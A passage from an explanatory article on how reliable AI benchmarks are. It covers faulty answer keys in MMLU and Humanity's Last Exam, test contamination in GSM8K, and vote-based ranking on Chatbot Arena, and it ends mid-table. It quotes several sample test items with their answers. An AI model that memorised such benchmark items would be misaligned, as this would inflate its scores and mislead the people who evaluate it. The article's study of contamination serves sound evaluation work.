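If a test of 1,000 items has 50 wrong answers in its key, its noise ceiling is 95%. A system that scores 97%, or 970 items, must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 20 of those 50 items, so m is at least 20/50, or 40%.

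A system that works out its answers independently should not match the key's mistakes so often. One that does may have seen the test items and their answers in training, or have learned the habits of the people who wrote them. It may also have learned a mistake innocently, from other web pages, if the mistake is a popular misconception. And if auditors estimated w from a sample, the ceiling is uncertain. A score above the ceiling therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove cheating.

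The highest score to expect on MMLU depends on how often a system's answers match the key on unclear items. A perfectly informed system would be marked wrong on the 1.42% of items with a wrong key. It would have to guess on items with no correct option, matching the key about a quarter of the time, and would match it about half the time on items with two correct options. Its expected score would be about 97.3% if it matched the key on every unclear item and about 94.4% if it matched on none. A score would therefore be suspicious at 99% but not at 95%.

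Wrong keys make good systems look alike, even below the ceiling. On a test with 5% wrong keys, a system with 98% accuracy on the sound items makes twice as many mistakes on them as a system with 99%. If neither ever matches a wrong key, they score 93.1% and 94.1%, so the weaker system appears to make only about a sixth more mistakes. Adding items of the same quality wouldn't help. MMLU already has so many that chance moves a score of 92% by only about half a point either way. The same reasoning applies to coding benchmarks in which faulty tests reject correct programs.

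### Moving the right answer

Someone who knows that the list from 25 to 100 has 76 numbers will choose 76 whether it is option A or option D. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) checked whether language models do the same by testing eleven open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on more than twenty variations of the test.

In one experiment they put the correct answer in the same position throughout MMLU. These are the scores of four of the models:

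| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 53.1% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 71.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4% | 56.5% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

Llama 2 7B scored lowest of the eleven models with the original answer order but highest when the correct answer was always A, evidently because it chose A very often whatever the question. Other models were biased toward C. These biases resemble the position bias of the LLM judges that compared two answers.

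This experiment exposes the bias but doesn't show how much it matters in ordinary use, because real exams don't put every correct answer under A. A random shuffle is closer to an order that a benchmark's makers might have chosen. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three subjects, after rewording questions with options like "all of the above" that depend on the order. Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and its score fell from about 41% to 33%, while the two best models kept their places. With only 300 questions, some of the changes in rank in the middle of the table could be chance. Two of the three subjects, College Chemistry and Global Facts, are also among those where Gema and colleagues found many faults.

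The scoring method is another source of differences. For the question about the list of numbers, three methods are in use:

- **Symbol scoring** shows the model all four options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- **Hybrid scoring** also shows all the options, but compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, "75", "76", "22" and "23", with an adjustment for length.
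- **Cloze scoring** never shows the options together. It puts each answer after the question separately and asks which is the most probable continuation.

Symbol scoring generally gave the highest scores and the strongest bias towards particular letters. Cloze scoring removed most of the bias, but it also lowered models' scores, and a test scored this way is no longer really multiple-choice. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise, though they acknowledge that it doesn't make rankings fully stable. Across the experiments, changing the scoring method, answer position or option symbols moved some models by as many as eight places in a ranking of eleven.

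The ranking stayed nearly the same when the researchers made other changes, such as removing the name of the subject from the instructions, writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or replacing the solved examples with trivial ones. MMLU rankings are therefore sensitive to a few specific choices, especially for small and medium-sized models whose true scores are close together, but they aren't arbitrary. The study's figures can't be applied to the reasoning models of 2026, because all the models it tested had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

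### One model, two scores

A dispute over LLaMA, Meta's first family of open models, showed that these details matter. The largest version, LLaMA 65B, had a much lower MMLU score on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without publishing them. Others ran the model with a different evaluation program, Stanford University's HELM, and got almost the same score as Meta.

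Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard ran on a program called the LM Evaluation Harness. Other programs used the same questions but implemented the test differently. Analytics India Magazine reports that this difference contributed to an argument about whether LLaMA was better than Falcon, a rival open model. Yao Fu, a researcher who tested both without special prompts, found that LLaMA did better on MMLU. A buyer who compared LLaMA's score from one program with Falcon's from another could not have known whether the models or the software caused the gap.

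Closed models had the same problem. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model while outside researchers measured 65.22%, even though both used five solved examples. Stanford CRFM blames unpublished prompts and private evaluation software, and recommends running every model through the same open program. This makes comparisons fairer, but a format that suits one model may still not suit another.

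### More options and harder questions

By 2024 the best models scored so close together on MMLU that differences caused by wrong answer keys or question format could easily be larger than the real differences between models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced a new set of tests because models were reaching human scores on the old ones, including MMLU, and some newer models showed signs of having trained on test data.

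*MMLU-Pro* (2024) presents a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions in 14 fields. The makers of MMLU-Pro removed easy factual questions and added problems that take several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

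A wider gap between two models' scores makes them easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the harder test measures the same thing more precisely. MMLU-Pro depends more on step-by-step reasoning than MMLU does, so the wider gap may reflect a difference in reasoning that MMLU hardly tested. Gema and colleagues also report that errors from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro, and a classifier built by Chandak and colleagues scored far above chance on it from the answer options alone.

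MMLU-Pro didn't stay hard for long. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a site that tracks benchmark scores, put the top models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro in 2026. The best models had passed 90% on the original MMLU by early 2025. Both tests can still show whether a small or new model has broad knowledge, but a difference of a point or two between top models is as likely to come from the harness or the answer key as from the models. Nobody seems to have estimated a noise ceiling for MMLU-Pro as carefully as Gema and colleagues did for MMLU, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 9% a better model could gain.

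### Keeping the questions that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was a response to saturation from a team that included Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU. It consists of closed-ended questions at the limit of human knowledge, written by experts around the world. Writers first had to test each question on leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the organisers rejected questions the models could answer. According to Scale AI, which ran the project with the Center for AI Safety, 13,000 questions went on to expert review, and the first public release had 3,000. The current version has 2,500.

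This filter guarantees a hard test, but it also favours questions with wrong answers in the key. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the supposed answer is wrong, and the filter cannot tell these apart. If a share w of the submitted questions have a wrong key, if models fail a share f of the sound ones, and if they never happen to match a wrong key, then the share of wrong keys after the filter is

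w′ = w / (w + (1 − w)f)

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key:

| Share of sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 50 | 6% |
| 30% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |

The writers are equally careful in all three cases, but as models improve, fewer sound questions get through, so mistakes make up a larger share of the test. Test builders who use this method therefore need increasingly strict review, even as the questions become harder for reviewers to check.

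HLE had two rounds of review, followed by a period for the public to report errors. But the instructions did not require reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for questions meant to challenge the world's leading specialists.

The filter also makes the first scores hard to interpret. The models used for filtering were bound to do badly on the remaining questions, as BERT was on the tasks chosen for SuperGLUE. Their low scores confirmed that the filter had worked but didn't measure how far the models were behind experts.

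### The audit of the chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed odd questions while testing its agents on HLE. It had experts and its own software check the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and found that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder reported the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

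One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only about five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that studies of the Earth's noble gases don't count it. It also called the question trivia rather than research and blamed the filter, which it thought had pushed writers towards trick questions that confused even their reviewers.

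Phan and colleagues responded with a new review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, which found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to mark a question as disputed, which they say was roughly the rule in FutureHouse's audit. They added that such disagreement is normal for expert-level tests and that physicians often disagree about complicated cases.

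The reply explains much of the difference between the two figures, and one expert's objection doesn't make an answer wrong. But the reply is less convincing as a defence of the questions. The reviewers' instructions required questions to have a single, objectively correct answer, and a question on which qualified experts disagree doesn't meet that standard, even if the answer key is right. At 18%, the problem would still be nearly three times as common as faults of all kinds in MMLU.

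### Correcting the exam

FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They accepted 668 without changes and corrected 1,143, though some corrections changed only the explanation accompanying the answer. They labelled the other 689 uncertain because nobody could settle them with the expertise available.

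One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. The task is to say what share of the draft is accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because different calculations on a chip can produce tiny numerical differences. But the question was about the theory, in which the share is exactly 1.

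Seven models took the original and the corrected test, without the questions that include images:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE | Corrected items only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
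| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

The last column covers only items whose question or answer changed. As in Virology, the errors distorted the absolute scores more than the ranking. The original scores were all 8 to 12 points too low, but correcting the items changed the order of the models only by breaking a tie. It also narrowed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9.

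The corrected version may in turn give models scores that are somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used the answers of several leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. Errors in the answer key were therefore easier to find when models answered correctly than when they made the same error. The team also included the developers of Qwen3-Max, but that model's score rose no more than the others' did.

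The same results allow a rough estimate of the original test's noise ceiling. Each model gains about a quarter as much on the full test as on the corrected items, so those items must make up about a quarter of the text-only questions. The original test would mark a fully correct system wrong on most of them. Allowing for some chance matches with the original answer key, such a system could expect to score between 75% and 80%, or less if many of the uncertain questions are also wrong.

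The best published scores haven't reached that level. In early 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Think was still below 50%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Codesota lists 54.0% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, though elsewhere the same page still gives the top score as under 35%. Stronger models have come out since then, so the record is probably higher. Developers may also use different versions of the test. IntuitionLabs reports that the organisers launched HLE-Rolling, which keeps accepting new questions, in October 2025. An HLE score therefore means little without the version, and a score of 90% on the original questions would need explaining before it was treated as progress.

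## GSM8K: test questions in the training data

Test questions in the training data make models look better than they are, whereas mistakes in an answer key usually make good models look worse. A model can get credit for remembering an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers have studied this closely on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems from 2021. Its questions and solutions are public, and it was one of the most influential benchmarks from 2022 to 2024.

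### Three years to 95%

In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, and the solver must calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. Each item has a question, a solution written in sentences and the final number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the dataset only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors. They also avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, so that models would not train on near copies of the test problems.

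The test portion has 1,319 problems. A typical harness shows the model five or eight solved problems, lets it write out its reasoning, and compares the last number in the response with the answer key, giving no partial credit. If the correct answer were 624, a response ending with "624 pages over 52 weeks" would get no credit because the program would read 52 as the answer.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model with ordinary fine-tuning would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that top models were scoring above 95% by June 2024. Better training or leaked test questions could explain such fast progress.

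### How questions leak and how to find out

The letter problem can most simply enter the training data through a web page that contains it word for word. A page may also contain a paraphrase, such as one in which Anna posts three pages to each of two cousins every Monday and Thursday. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews research on these routes and less obvious ones. For example, developers may train on a dataset derived from the benchmark, or test many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the best one. In the last case, the questions are not in the training data, but they still influence which version the developer releases.

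Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. A match proves that the text was in the data, but a search for exact wording misses reworded questions, so careful developers also look for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can't run these checks on most leading models because they don't have the training data.

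Researchers can give a model the first half of a GSM8K problem and check whether it continues with the original names and numbers. If it does so for many problems, it has almost certainly seen them. If it doesn't, it may still have learned from them without being able to recite them. A subtler version measures the probability the model assigns to the test's text.

Neither method shows how much the leak raised the score. To measure that, researchers need to compare the model's accuracy on the old problems with its accuracy on new ones that are equally hard.

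### A thousand new problems

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned such a set, GSM1k, for about $180,000. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a similar number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length, without help from a language model. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The researchers discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

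They tested in three ways whether GSM1k matches GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data is older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak for at least one of them, a version of GPT-2, because it scored below 1% on each.

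The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The last column comes from a second run, with a different answer format and worked examples that did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
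| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

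Results for single models are less certain than the pattern across a model family. With test sets of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points for a model that scores 50% and two points for one that scores 90%. The gap also depends on the prompt. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 19% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76% with the second, presumably because the program could not read the model's answers in the first format. It did three points better on the new problems with the first prompt and six points worse with the second.

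Even the models with large drops had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

### Why strong models may show no drop

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' results. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

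Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a model has memorised a share s of the test answers and solves a share a of problems it has not seen. Its score on the old test is s + (1 − s)a, so its drop on new problems is

s + (1 − s)a − a = s(1 − a)

Memorising about one answer in eight would account for Phi-2's drop of 6 points from about 50%. GPT-4o solved 93% of the new problems, so even if it had memorised a quarter of the old answers, its score would have dropped by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance. If a strong model's score does not drop, that is therefore good evidence that the score is about right, but weak evidence that the training data was clean.

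To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each piece of text, given the pieces before it, and c is the number of characters, which makes long and short problems comparable. Models that gave the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score. The body of the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the abstract reports 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a stronger link.

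Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models are exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that grades each step of a solution, and training with this grader may have given it information about the right steps. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability but hardly dropped. Their training data is public and contains a very small number of GSM8K problems. A small leak may therefore do no harm, and a model can be fitted too closely to a test without having seen its text.

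### Changed numbers and an extra clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. One problem describes a collection of 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and the rest bouncy balls. Its template keeps the structure and changes the numbers. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

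They also made some problems longer. In the basic version of one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The longest version adds a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the same call costs $18.

The questions in another set, GSM-NoOp, include a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

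| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3 mini (128k) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B chat | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on average, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that test questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the steps they saw in training. They stressed that scores varied between versions of the same problems. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best of the 50 sets than on its worst.

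### The statistical objections

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that such variation is to be expected. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the number it solves has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4, so scores from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable.

They then compared each model's score on the 100 original problems with its average on the new versions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives the base models of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the new versions as the chat models, although their scores on the original problems differ widely. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found weak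 evidence of a general decline across independent models taken together.

The new numbers were also harder. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500, while the original total was 62. The critics estimated from separate addition tests that Phi-3.5 mini would get all three sums right 82% of the time with the template's numbers and 87% with numbers close to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from only one template. Longer problems also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Even if it planned every solution perfectly, a model with 97% accuracy at each step would get 89% of four-step problems right but only 78% of eight-step ones.

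In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues granted that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it again whenever only the names change, so there should be almost no variation. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. This is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't establish that the models aren't reasoning, since a solver that reasons can still make slips. It also has nothing to do with whether test questions leaked.

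Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. The new versions of the problems contained larger numbers overall, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. All 20 are older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

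### The irrelevant clause in 2026

None of these objections explains the drops on GSM-NoOp, which were significant for every model. But some of the added clauses may have been relevant. For example, a reader might reasonably suppose that a problem mentions five small kiwis because they shouldn't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 test of this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new clauses. When all 945 were included, the large drop reappeared. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 clauses it judged truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount for purchases of 50 or more items when the customer buys fewer. On these, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

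GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the experiment used a version from the time of the Apple study. If an old model can also ignore clearly irrelevant clauses, ambiguity probably caused much of the original drop, and the newer models' success is not mainly a sign of progress. But ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake in the Apple study. One problem gave current prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices and answered $261.90.

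A language model filtered out the clauses it judged unfair, and it may have rejected the ones that mislead language models. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops remained negligible, but human judges would be more convincing. With 117 items, the test could also miss a real loss of a few points. Still, there is now no good evidence that leading models lose many points when a problem gets new numbers or a plainly irrelevant clause, although they do change their answers when a clause might matter.

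### Practice without a leak

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test questions. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a large set of word problems that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in code. Fine-tuning a small Phi model on them raised its GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes training on similar problems or question formats, and choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark scores. They don't regard it as cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading if some models have had more of it than others.

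To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They used a formula to separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and amount of training:

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, cₑ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and ε is random variation. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power. This lead was 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU.

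Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. In another experiment, they fine-tuned only some of the older models this way. These models gained a 22-point lead over the others on GSM8K, but the lead vanished once the researchers had fine-tuned both groups.

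A further test suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause, at least for multiple-choice questions. Newer models had no significant lead on the science test ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag when the researchers presented one answer at a time. The newer models did better when the same questions were in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, although memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

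Skill at word problems is real even if it comes from practising them, and people who use a model without training it further benefit from that practice. Giving models equal practice matters for testing a different claim, that newer models make better use of the same computing power. After this adjustment, little of the newer models' apparent progress in that respect remained.

### Mistakes that a cleaner test reveals

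As on MMLU, faulty questions make good models look more alike than they are. If 2% of GSM8K's test questions (about 26) are faulty, they account for a large part of the gap between a score above 95% and a perfect score.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed or corrected faulty items in fifteen benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems and consistently made mistakes on certain kinds of problem. Errors in the original answer keys had hidden these failures, because readers could attribute the few remaining wrong answers to bad questions. These mistakes matter more than the average score to someone who needs a model to be right every time.

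### What a drop on fresh items proves

If the new problems are equally hard and the drop is larger than chance would produce, the old score overstated how well the model handles such problems, whatever caused the drop. Researchers need further evidence, such as a completion test or a search of the training data, to show that the model had seen the test questions. They would have to rule out arithmetic slips, ambiguous wording and answers that the scoring program parsed incorrectly before concluding that the model can't reason. If it still solves half of the new problems, that is evidence against this conclusion.

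Training on word problems helps with both GSM8K and GSM1k, so it may explain a model's score even when that score doesn't drop on GSM1k. New problems of the same kind can confirm that a model solves grade-school word problems, but researchers need different kinds of problems to test whether it reasons well about anything else.

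## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

Developers can't train on a question that nobody has asked yet, so a test that uses live questions from the public should be harder to contaminate than GSM8K. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities launched such a test, the website Chatbot Arena, in May 2023. It has no fixed questions or answer key. Visitors ask whatever they like and vote on the answers, and the site ranks the models by those votes. The project was first named LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now a company named Arena. By spring 2025 it had collected about 3 million votes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

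### From votes to ratings

Suppose a visitor asks for a polite letter to a noisy neighbour. The site picks two models and shows both letters, but hides the models' names until after the vote so that voters can't go by reputation. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for "both are bad".

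A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. Each model i has a rating Rᵢ, and the probability that voters prefer it to model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

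A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of their direct comparisons, rising to about 64% with a 100-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead.

The method can also compare models that voters have never seen side by side. If voters prefer A to B in 60% of cases, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they prefer B to C equally often, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. But preferences may not follow this rule, since A may be better than B at writing letters and worse than C at writing code. Luce's axiom, a principle of choice theory, justifies multiplying the odds, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) identifies cases in Chatbot Arena where the axiom fails.

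Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 1,400 means nothing by itself. A model's rating shows only that voters like it better than models with lower ratings, not that it is good. Voters can judge absolute quality by pressing "both are bad", but that judgment is of little use in ranking models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves such votes out of its analysis and treats a tie as half a win for each side.

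Ratings also have a margin of error. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that a model with n votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The leaderboard's ranks account for this uncertainty, but news reports about a new number one often don't.

### Longer answers win votes

LMSYS asked in *Does style matter?* (August 2024) why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low, when people's everyday experience suggested otherwise. The suspected cause was the form of the answers, since voters may prefer a long answer with headings and bullet points to a short one with the same content, as LLM judges do.

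Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the correction, which they call style control. They give style its own term in the rating formula. If length is the only feature, A's effective lead over B in a particular battle, as the site calls a comparison, is

(R_A − R_B) + γz, where z = (length of A's answer − length of B's) / (sum of both lengths)

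The program uses all the votes to estimate the ratings and γ, the effect of length, together. Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it proportional. Twenty extra words give a z of only 0.02 when the other answer has 500 words, but 0.33 when it has 20.

Suppose γ is 80 points and A's answers are always three times as long as B's, so z is 0.5. Length then gives A a 40-point advantage. If A leads by 30 points without the correction, it trails by 10 with it.

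Li and colleagues controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The correction may also take away credit that a model deserves. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer than one that doesn't, and is often better. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis can't show whether voters preferred an answer for its length or its content, because they only observed votes and didn't run an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same. Style control also doesn't correct for other ways to please a voter, such as flattery or a confident tone, unless somebody measures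 them and adds them to the formula.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues examined whether developers compete on equal terms. They combined about 2 million recorded battles with the site's rating tables for 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out unreleased models, so from January to March 2025 they also ran a program that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the two models who they were. The site discards battles in which models reveal their identity, so the program didn't affect the ratings.

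Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere submits models to Chatbot Arena. The researchers disclose this and say they began the study when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few battles. Their ties to Cohere are a reason to check their interpretations carefully, but not to dismiss their counts.

The program found 27 unreleased models from Meta in the weeks before the company launched Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. It found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Asking a model who made it is not fully reliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and seven of Meta's 27 models gave their identity four times or fewer. The other 20 did so at least eight times each. LMArena didn't dispute the count in its reply.

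A developer that tests many variants in private can publish only the one with the highest score. Some of that variant's lead will be luck. If 10 variants are identical and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. With 27 variants, it will be about 2 standard errors too high. The table shows this effect in rating points after 3,000 votes per variant. The last two columns assume that the variants' true ratings also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example.

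| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Identical variants: excess in points, all luck | Different variants: lead of the best over the average | Part of that lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
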